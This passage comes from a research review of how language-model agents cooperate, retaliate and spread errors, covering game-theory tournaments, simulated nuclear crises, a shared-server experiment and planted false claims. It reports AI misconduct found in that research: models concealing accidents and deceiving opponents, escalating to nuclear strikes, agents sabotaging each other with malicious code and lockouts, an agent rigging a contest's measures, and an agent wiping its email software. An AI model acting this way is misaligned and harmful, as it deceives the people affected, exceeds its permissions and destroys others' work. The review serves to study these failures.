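| After both defected | 40% | 16% | 15% |

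The models behaved almost identically as long as nobody defected. Suppose two copies of a model followed these averages as fixed rules and one copy defected by mistake. A Claude 3 Haiku pair would need about 3 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, a GPT-4o mini pair about 12, and a Gemini pair about 49. Matches lasted at most 30 rounds and most were much shorter, so a typical Gemini pair would still be in conflict at the end. These estimates are rough because the averages mix reactions to very different opponents.

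Claude forgave far more often than the one-third limit for generous tit for tat, so a partner could have profited by defecting now and then. Claude still grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini shrank to three and Gemini grew to six. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little.

Forgiveness also depended on the opponents. When GPT-4o mini played among the coded strategies, it cooperated after only 16% of the rounds in which the other player alone had defected, about a third of its rate when playing among language models. Gemini's rate rose from 3% to 11% when the researchers kept a random player in the population.

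### Newer models

Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and both models in Willis and colleagues' experiment date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025. Google's model was the harshest of the three companies' models in 2025, but a newer Google model was the most cooperative of the three in a later experiment. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had each of five newer models play against itself, for a total of 10,000 games of ten rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in 68–87% of its moves, depending on the size of the payoffs, while GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 44–68% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37–45%.

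The set-up had changed too. The game was a criminal interrogation with penalties instead of rewards, the players knew which round was the last, and the prompt told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The new models or the new set-up could have reversed the order. Either way, the company that made an agent is a poor predictor of whether it will forgive.

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the size of the payoffs affects cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by the same amount doesn't change which move has the higher payoff or how patient a player must be to cooperate. Yet Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its moves at one scale and 91% at another. The other models' cooperation rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points.

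Telling a model to be cooperative or selfish sometimes had the opposite effect. Qwen3-235B cooperated in 80% of its moves when told it was selfish and in 7% when told it was cooperative. Han and colleagues think this most likely happened because the story is ambiguous, since a cooperative suspect could be helping a partner in crime or helping the police.

They also compared each player's ten moves with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. At the smallest and largest payoffs, the models departed from the nearest rule in 0.3 to 2.2 of the ten rounds on average. A departure is an error only if that rule was the model's actual strategy. The model may have been using another one, such as the grim trigger or a plan to defect in the last round, so these figures are not necessarily an error rate of 3–22% that can be used in the arithmetic of noisy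 tournaments. Picking the nearest rule afterwards also lowers the count. Even a player who tossed a coin for every move would depart from the nearer of "always cooperate" and "always defect" in only 3.8 rounds on average.

In all five models, a player's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. For Claude the difference was modest. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after it had defected. Models like these do not play much like tit for tat, even when they cooperate about as often overall. A player that mostly repeats its own moves may be equally slow to start or end a feud.

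### Distrust without a betrayal

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) looked for a model's reasons for retaliating in the text it writes before it moves, because its choices alone don't reveal them. A small open model with 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek released in 2025, played 250 games of 30 rounds against five coded strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit for tat and the grim trigger. The model saw the last ten rounds, and the prompt gave a 70% chance of another round. After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured which type of opponent the model considered most likely and which move it favoured.

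Thinking generally helped the model. Against an opponent that always cooperated, for instance, it usually recognised the strategy and started exploiting it. But thinking made the model do worse against tit for tat, where cooperation is the best reply. Its probability of cooperating fell from 71% before thinking to 35% afterwards.

The model also got worse at identifying its opponent as the game went on. The average probability it gave to the right type fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, and the probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. It increasingly took its opponent for one that always defects. In 95% of the rounds in which it misidentified tit for tat, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it.

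Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including those by Akata and Fontana, to support the view that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal. In their own games against tit for tat, the opponent never betrayed the model, because tit for tat defects only in response to a defection. But ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent is tit for tat, a grim trigger that has already been set off or a constant defector. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that failing to identify the right type is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning. The model could have found out whether it was playing tit for tat by cooperating once, since tit for tat would have cooperated in the next round.

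The written reasoning was incomplete. The researchers also used a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce. In 71% of rounds, the technique detected words about punishment and retaliation that did not appear in the text. In one game against tit for tat, it detected words about exploitation hundreds of words or word fragments before the model first wrote about exploitation.

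The evidence comes from one small model playing against fixed strategies, and larger models may recover more easily. The record of moves was accurate, as it was in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and Han and colleagues' games, so distrust grew without any false information.

### Sharing a pool

In a group, a player that withholds cooperation to punish one member usually hurts the others too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of situation in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, with six players who started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then saw what the others had put in. The players kept their remaining units if the pool reached 120; otherwise, they lost everything with probability *p*.

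If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only if *p* is above one half.

The researchers first formed groups from copies of a single model. Copies of Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed close to 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 contributed much more. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when there was no risk and the money was wasted. The researchers separately asked the models which choice paid more. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but still contributed about the same amount.

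Habitual cooperation helps when agents can misread each other, because a player that sticks to its usual contribution does not retaliate. But a group that relies on it can fail when one player has a different habit. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of only Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. If five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth stops at 18, the pool ends at 118, with no rounds left to make up the difference.

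Qwen skipped payments in the last round because of the timing, not the group's need. In groups of its own copies, it skipped the payment as often when the group needed it to reach the target as when the others' fair shares would have been enough. A partner that saw only that the group had missed its target could easily have mistaken this for a calculated betrayal.

Hammond and colleagues' driving test, which used models trained on different countries' rules, is a simpler case of clashing habits because no model could gain by blocking the emergency vehicle. Each model might have done well with others trained on the same rules.

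Agents can also do worse when they share the same habits. Anthropic reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. It gives no figures and does not say when they defected. One possible explanation is that agents that reason alike also pick the same moment to take advantage of the others. In theory, similar agents can use their similarity to cooperate, but only if they take it into account when they choose.

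In a second experiment by Anthropic, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second, to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A single agent serving every user would not have to guess what other agents would do. In four simulated settings with shared resources, Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement with giving each user a separate agent. The group did worse with separate agents.

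### How much depends on the wording

How a model plays may depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Their prompt told the model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and they presented this description in three formats. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, identifies the formats as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list and a table.

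When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98% of their moves with the prose description and in 23% with the bulleted one. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt described the game had a smaller effect, shifting GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points. Changing the format of the record of past moves shifted it by 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models.

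Switching from prose to bullets often had a larger effect when two models played each other than when a model played a fixed opponent. The switch changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed opponents and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but it shrank for DeepSeek.

Repeated play is a likely reason. If a format makes a model slightly more likely to defect, a partner that always cooperates will not react, but a copy of the model may retaliate. The first player may then retaliate in turn, and the pair can end up in a retaliatory equilibrium instead of a cooperative one. Ye and colleagues measured how much the effect grew but did not establish that this was the cause.

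These results are strong evidence against treating any single rate of cooperation as a property of a model. They also undermine labels such as "forgiving" for Claude or "ruthless" for Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave all their models the same prompt, but a different format might have ranked the models differently.

Comparisons that kept the wording the same are more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 85% to 2% when the prompt gave a higher chance of the game ending, a change in the direction theory predicts. Even these comparisons warrant some caution, because Han and colleagues showed that models can react strongly to numerical changes that should not matter.

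Willis and colleagues' finding about errors is also fairly reliable. Errors reduced the payoffs of both models' cooperative strategies with all three prompts, and once a model has written a strategy as a program, that program cannot react to wording. But the size of the loss depended greatly on the prompt, ranging from 0.08 to 0.92 points a round.

Huynh and colleagues tested their result with several changes to the prompt's wording. Two rephrased prompts barely changed any model's contributions except Grok's. Removing hints about an equal split did not reduce any model's contribution, and it nearly doubled Qwen's. The wasted contributions at zero risk changed more. Claude's and Gemini's fell from about 20 units to about 1 when the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, but both models still contributed their usual share when the risk was 10%.

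Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one prompt, so their model may lose trust at a different speed with other prompts. The ambiguity that contributed to its distrust does not depend on the prompt, because a player that remembers only the last few rounds cannot tell who started a long run of mutual defection.

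## Simulated conflicts: accidents and conflicting orders taken for hostility

In most of the laboratory games, the record of moves was exact and nobody defected by accident, so those games don't show how agents respond to an act that only looks hostile. Two experiments from 2026 built such acts into their design. In the first, random accidents made the actions of simulated national leaders more aggressive than the leaders had intended. In the second, three agents on a shared server had conflicting orders, so each agent's ordinary work interfered with the others'.

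### A nuclear crisis with hidden accidents

Researchers already knew that language models tend to escalate when they play the leaders of states. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time run eight simulated nations for 14 days of game time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in that experiment were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear attack.

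*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) added accidents to this kind of game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and separately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's announcements and actions only afterwards.

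The models chose from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional fighting to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models did not see these values.

Accidents could happen when a side chose an option on the nuclear part of the scale, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The action then had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than intended, depending on how high the risk of miscalculation seemed. The side that had the accident knew about it, but the opponent saw only the more aggressive action, much as the agent in the codebase saw only a missing folder.

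### Accidents that nobody admitted

There were 46 accidents, spread across 18 of the 21 games (86%). The game informed the side responsible and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever told its opponent. Some planned to use the confusion instead. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini decided to exploit its opponent's probable belief that Gemini took more risks than it really did.

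Like a contrite tit-for-tat player, the models had information showing when they were at fault, but they never used it to apologise. Admitting fault might not have helped, though, because a side that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed that the escalation was an accident.

Payne writes that opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. He supports the claim with two quotations but doesn't count how often opponents made this mistake. In one quotation, Gemini notes that Claude has gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns, and takes this as proof that Claude will break international norms to avoid looking weak.

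Gemini had good reason to think so. Even if every action had a 15% chance of going wrong, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Claude also deceived its opponents regularly. It mostly kept to its signals at low levels of conflict, but its actions exceeded them 70% of the time in the middle of the scale and 60% of the time near the top. Accidents probably account for only a minority of those cases, so an opponent that treated them all as deliberate would have been right most of the time.

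GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals in only about 10% of its actions, so an accident would have been a much better guess in its case. Payne reports accidents by side but not by model, so it is unclear how often opponents faced each situation.

The game's design also encouraged opponents to read accidents as hostile. Each side saw a list of the other's last five signals and actions, which flagged any action that went far beyond its signal as a major escalation. If the action involved nuclear weapons, it also went into a second list of "significant past deceptions", where it faded by about 15% a turn. This rule compared only signals and visible actions, so a large enough accident would also have been listed as a deception, even though it was unintended.

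### Why nobody backed down

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall, with rates of 75% for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. The measure is rough, because Payne counted a match whenever the two were within 50 points, while the options are about 10 points apart in conventional war and up to 150 points apart near the top. A full-scale assault after an announcement of military exercises would count as a match, but a demonstration nuclear detonation after an announcement of forward nuclear deployment would not count.

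Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. The rate was lower when the action reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes. Payne gives 18% in one analysis and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. We would need a baseline, such as how often models de-escalated after ordinary moves, to tell whether nuclear threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

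No side chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which included a symbolic gesture of restraint and a proposal for a ceasefire. The mildest action any side took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

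The scoring offers a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and neither side gained from mutual restraint. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, one side's gain was always the other's loss.

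Two games ended in all-out nuclear attacks that nobody had ordered. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes on military targets in the other, but accidents turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini launched the only deliberate attack of this kind. Both of GPT-5.2's accidents happened on the last turn of a game, so no opponent had the chance to misread them. They show how much damage an execution error can do when the chosen action is already severe, but not how a misunderstanding leads to retaliation.

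Models also underestimated their opponents' aggression. On average, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents' next action to be 43 points less aggressive than it was, while Gemini expected it to be 55 points more aggressive. But just before the tactical strikes that became an all-out attack, Gemini had forecast a purely conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened stronger action than it took.

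Models could recognise a dangerous spiral and still escalate. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, because backing down would show its rivals that pressure worked. Jervis blamed such spirals partly on a failure to understand them, but that does not explain Claude's choice in the second game.

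### How much the set-up decided

The prompts gave both sides reasons to expect the worst. Alpha's intelligence report described Beta's leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 cited that profile when it judged its opponent in the third turn of one game, so at least some of the reasoning based on the opponent's character came from the prompt. In one scenario, the models were warned that allies would defect from a leader who backed down. In another, they were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, which is close to an instruction to act on the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

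Payne answers that each model played both roles and kept its own style in each, so the profiles cannot have determined the results. In the scenario about allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The rules and prompts were the same, so this contrast is good evidence that the models differ. But every game used these profiles and an alarming scenario, so the comparison cannot show how much those raised the general level of conflict.

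Other experiments suggest that the effect could be large. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, in ten runs per condition. When they added fewer than 50 words asking each nation to write private thoughts about de-escalation, the average escalation score fell by 57%. Almost eliminating the randomness in the model's output cut the score by 48%. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight newer models, and prompts that primed them for coercion made all eight escalate more.

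An instruction unrelated to the conflict can change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise the only nuclear power in a game, which was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of runs. It launched in 93% when told to write its analysis in English, the language of the prompt, and in 37% when told to write it in Japanese.

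GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario that Touchent tried, but it never deliberately ordered an all-out attack in Payne's games. The results are compatible, because in Touchent's scenarios the opponent could not retaliate and the decision came in the last round. Neither result describes how GPT-5.2 behaves in conflicts generally.

Twenty-one games are also few for behaviour this variable. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question to eight models five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. Two models that played a scenario once might well have produced a different result if they had played it again.

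GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight in games with a deadline, counting both sides of its game against itself. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, including those about a first strike and the overthrow of the government, so the alarming text may have contributed. Jensen and colleagues found that sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike led three of their eight models to choose nuclear options more often.

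Payne ran no games without the accident rule, and comparing the 18 games that had accidents with the three that had none would be misleading. Accidents could happen only after a side had turned to nuclear options, so a calm game had few chances for one. The 40-turn game between copies of GPT-5.2 cannot have had an accident, because it would have pushed one side above the level where both stayed. More escalation therefore meant more accidents, whether or not the accidents caused further escalation.

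### Three agents, one server

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript in one episode). Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Nobody told the copies about each other. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

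Each agent's progress looked like interference to the others. All the models quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work, and their methods became more aggressive over time. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. An agent that investigated might therefore have blamed the wrong one.

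At first the agents were wrong to assume ill will, because the others were only following orders. Once the sabotage began, each agent was right that the others were working against it. The inferring agents in Mahadew and Shock's matches made each other hostile in much the same way. Anthropic quotes some of the agents' reasoning but doesn't report how many wrongly assumed ill will before the sabotage began.

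Misattribution may also explain less than it seems to, because the orders really did conflict, and an agent intent on finishing its task might remove anything in its way, whoever had put it there. Anderson, whose review also covers the real intrusion by OpenAI agents, leans towards this explanation. He expects overeager agents to turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflict, even in settings meant to be cooperative. The agents could also easily use force. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrative control of the machine and could remove the others' access.

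### Lockouts, truces and a contest

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all the agents agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly reached a settlement within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

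In many of the successful episodes, agents made peace through text files and the notes attached to code changes. They worked out that the others had conflicting orders, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. Talking is also a remedy in Baliga and Sjöström's model, and these agents started talking though nobody had told them there was anyone to talk to.

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. An agent that has locked the others out can set the terms of the truce. A lockout is also easy to undo, unlike the destruction of the only copy of somebody's work.

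Copies of one model may also reach a truce more easily than different models would. If one Mythos 5 agent concludes that the others probably have conflicting orders, the other two are likely to conclude the same from similar evidence. A group that included one Opus 4.6 agent might keep fighting, but every episode used three copies of the same model, so this is untested.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter with a contest, comparing how well the program performed in each language and letting the winner keep it. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the program.

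By accepting a common standard, the agents avoided the kind of conflict that Stastny and colleagues studied, but one agent had chosen that standard for the result it would produce. The two losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for. The agents that asked a person to step in left that decision to someone entitled to make it.

### Misreadings in a live test

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty researchers to try to break a group of agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own machines. In two of the incidents, agents misread messages or actions by agents.

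An agent called Ash wiped its email software because a researcher wanted it to delete a message containing a made-up password. Ash then published its own account of what happened. The next day, the team learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, although the password's owner had asked for the deletion.

A second agent, Flux, saw its own messages in a shared channel and thought another copy of itself had written them. It posted its source code so the two could compare, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not step in.

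These cases show that agents can misread each other even without an accident rule or conflicting orders. They are single cases from a project that set out to find failures, so they don't indicate how often this happens. Ash's accuser knew about the deletion but was wrong about who had approved it. Flux was wrong about who had sent the messages and needed a reliable way to recognise its own. Better information about intentions would not have helped it.

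### What a proper control would separate

In Payne's games, an opponent sees the same thing whether an escalation is accidental or deliberate. A harsh reaction to an accident therefore does not prove that the opponent misread it. A proper control would return to the turn in which an accident happened and replay the game from there many times, in three versions:

| Version | What the opponent sees |
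|---|---|
| No accident | The action as intended |
| Hidden accident | The more aggressive action |
| Disclosed accident | The more aggressive action, with a notice from the game that it was unintended |

Comparing the first two versions would show the total effect of the accident, and comparing the last two would show how much of it comes from not knowing the cause. Opponents might still retaliate after a disclosed accident, either because of the damage or, like Green and Porter's firms, as a matter of policy.

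Before each reply, researchers could also have the opponent estimate the probability of an accident, then compare the estimate with the true rate. Payne has published his code and results, so others could run this test and add a condition with neutral leader profiles.

The server experiment needs different controls. In one, researchers would tell each agent at the start that two others had different orders. If the agents sabotaged each other anyway, the conflict between their orders would be a better explanation than misattribution. In another, an agent would work alone while a scheduled maintenance job kept restoring the old program. An agent that blamed a saboteur there would clearly be wrong. Researchers could also give some groups a message channel and put different models in the same group, to find out how much the truces depended on communication and on the mix of models.

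### Better judgement or faster action

Anthropic's newer models were better at getting out of a conflict, but all the models quickly made the first mistake of assuming that they were being obstructed deliberately. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that the ability to carry out tasks and the tendency to cooperate are separate, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. The newer models were also trained differently, so greater capability may not be the reason they reached truces more often.

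In Payne's games, the model that predicted its opponents best also escalated to threats against cities most often. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by 85 points on average, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude reached the level of threats against cities in 64% of its games, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Gemini. Accurate forecasts may have helped it judge how far it needed to escalate to come out ahead, which the scoring rewarded. But predicting an action is different from judging whether it was an accident. Newer models have also since replaced all three.

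To tell better judgement from faster action, researchers would need to know when an agent in each episode on the server first acted against the others and when it first worked out that they had conflicting orders. A model that misreads the situation less would find the right explanation before doing any harm. Anthropic reports the time to settlement, which can be short even when an agent locks the others out before working out their orders.

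## Experiments on groups: how one agent's error spreads to others

Agents that share a goal have no reason to punish each other, but they can still do damage by trusting each other's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer with four agents. The forecasting agent misreads a chart and predicts demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. The other three agents do their jobs correctly but rely on the wrong forecast.

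### A simple count

Suppose each agent that accepts a false claim passes it to three others, and half of them accept it. Each error then produces 1.5 more on average, so the number of newly affected agents grows from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on. If checking cuts the acceptance rate to 30%, each error produces only 0.9 more, and the claim eventually dies out. The average number of affected agents, including the first, is then

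1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Individual cases vary widely around these averages. At a 30% acceptance rate, 34% of errors stop at the first agent because all three recipients reject the claim, while a few affect far more than ten agents. Even at 50%, about 24% of errors die out by chance. A team could see several errors die out and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The count also assumes that every message reaches new agents. In a small group, there are soon no new agents left to convince. But if messages travel in loops, an agent may receive the same claim from several others and mistake repetition for confirmation. If each message has a 30% chance of convincing it, three messages have a 66% chance.

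An agent's error can also spread through shared memory, since a claim saved in a common document can mislead new readers long after the agent stops repeating it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) sets up a study of this problem in which agents have private memories and can search a simulated web and add articles to it.

Finally, the count treats each recipient's judgement as independent. Three copies of one model may all accept a claim or all reject it, and a fourth copy that checks their work may miss the same errors.

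### Planting a false claim

Earlier research mostly classified failures after they had happened. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cemri's team found 14 types of failure in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the work. These categories help to diagnose a failed run, but they don't measure how far an error spreads.

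Xie and colleagues planted single false claims and followed them. Their model extends the simple count to networks. Let *b* be the chance that an agent's message convinces a recipient in one round, and *r* the chance that an agent drops a claim it has accepted. If agent *i* currently holds the claim with probability *s*ᵢ, its probability in the next round is

(1 − *r*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × (1 − ∏(1 − *b* *s*ⱼ)),

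where the product covers every agent *j* that agent *i* hears from. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that at least one colleague has just convinced it. While few agents hold the claim, it grows if *b* × ρ is greater than *r*. Here ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, measures how densely the network is connected. It is 4 for five agents that all hear each other, and 2 for a manager and four workers who communicate only with the manager.

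To fit the model, the researchers gave one agent in a group of five a meaningless codeword and recorded which others repeated it. The estimated value of *b* was 37% when all the agents heard each other, 67% with a manager in the middle and 92% in a one-way chain. The agents almost never dropped the codeword. Repeating a codeword doesn't require believing anything, so these figures may overstate how readily agents accept false claims.

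The growth condition also fails for chains. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an agent that sent it, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet an error can reach every agent in the chain without multiplying, as long as each agent accepts it from the one before. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

In their main experiment, the researchers built teams of three or four agents with six popular frameworks, which are software packages for organising agents. The teams included agents whose job was to review the work. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, the error reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, it reached 89% of agents on average.

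Agents are supposed to obey their standing instructions, so this experiment shows how an error spreads once an agent is committed to it. Ordinary mistakes may spread much less. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely affected the final result, although in one framework it did so in 47% of runs on maths problems. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it affected the final result in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. The teams and their connections were the same, so the difference came from the message's wording.

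How far the error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a manager coordinated the workers, an error planted in the manager reached the whole team. When the error started with a worker, the average infection rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also argue that groups become harder to correct over time. Their evidence is that 1.0 rounds of work were affected before a correction at step 2, compared with 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. This shows that a later correction leaves more work to repair, but not that agents resist it more.

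### Checking and blocking

The researchers then tested a program that sits between the agents, splits each message into separate claims and checks them against what it has already confirmed. It returns false claims to the sender for correction. The program kept the error out of the final result in 89–94% of runs, depending on how strict the checking was, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages before sending them.

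Detecting errors was not enough to stop them from spreading. In a version of the defence that checked claims but did not block any, only 3% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2% with no defence.

The effect is consistent with the simple count. In one framework, the lightest version of the program cut the estimated chance of convincing a recipient from 42% to 7%, and the share of affected agents fell from 80% to 18%. The strictest version cut the share to 4%, but across the whole experiment it used 2.7 times as many tokens (units of text) per successful run as the lightest. The program could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for it, which a team working on a new problem might not have.

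### When later agents revise earlier work

Passing work through several agents can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucinations, false or unsupported statements that models produce without anyone planting them. In 500 chains of two or three models, each model after the first revised the earlier answers to a question about a subject such as DNA or the Roman Empire. In the three-model chains, the hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

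The researchers also traced individual claims from one answer to the next. The later model corrected or weakened 55% of them, passed on 21% with the error intact and made 7% worse. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the models also deleted or introduced errors into some correct statements.

The fall in hallucinations may be due as much to the choice of models as to the revision. The reported averages match only if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. For example, Llama's average for the whole experiment is identical to the final score of the three-model chains to six decimal places. Llama might have scored well in any position. But revision probably did help, because when Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, below GPT-5.3's score when it wrote first.

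Rewriting a text is riskier without access to the original. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly, for instance for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and tried to answer the same questions after each rewrite. Hammond and colleagues use the test to illustrate how facts can degrade as a text passes through several models, even if nobody intends to mislead. A rewrite can lower the score by omitting a fact or by getting it wrong, so the test doesn't separate lost information from false information.

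### One mistaken agent or a mistaken group

An error that reaches one member of a team does much less damage than an error that reaches everyone. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases using three open Qwen models and six ways of organising a team. The agents answered questions that required them to combine facts from several documents. Inserting false information into one agent's input lowered the teams' accuracy by 2–4 percentage points on average, while inserting it into the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16–27 points.

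The small loss that Yu and colleagues found with one misled agent is compatible with Xie and colleagues' results. Yu and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, not how many agents repeated the error. The misled agent also had no instruction to stand by the error, and the other agents still had the correct information.

The largest of the three models was the most accurate on clean inputs, but its teams still lost 21–33 points when every member received the false information.

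Yu and colleagues also tried to use the behaviour of individual agents to predict how strongly an error would affect a team's output. They estimated how much an error changed each agent's input and how much that changed the agent's output, then combined these estimates along the team's workflow. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 60% of a distortion and the next passes on half of what it receives, 30% of the distortion reaches the final output.

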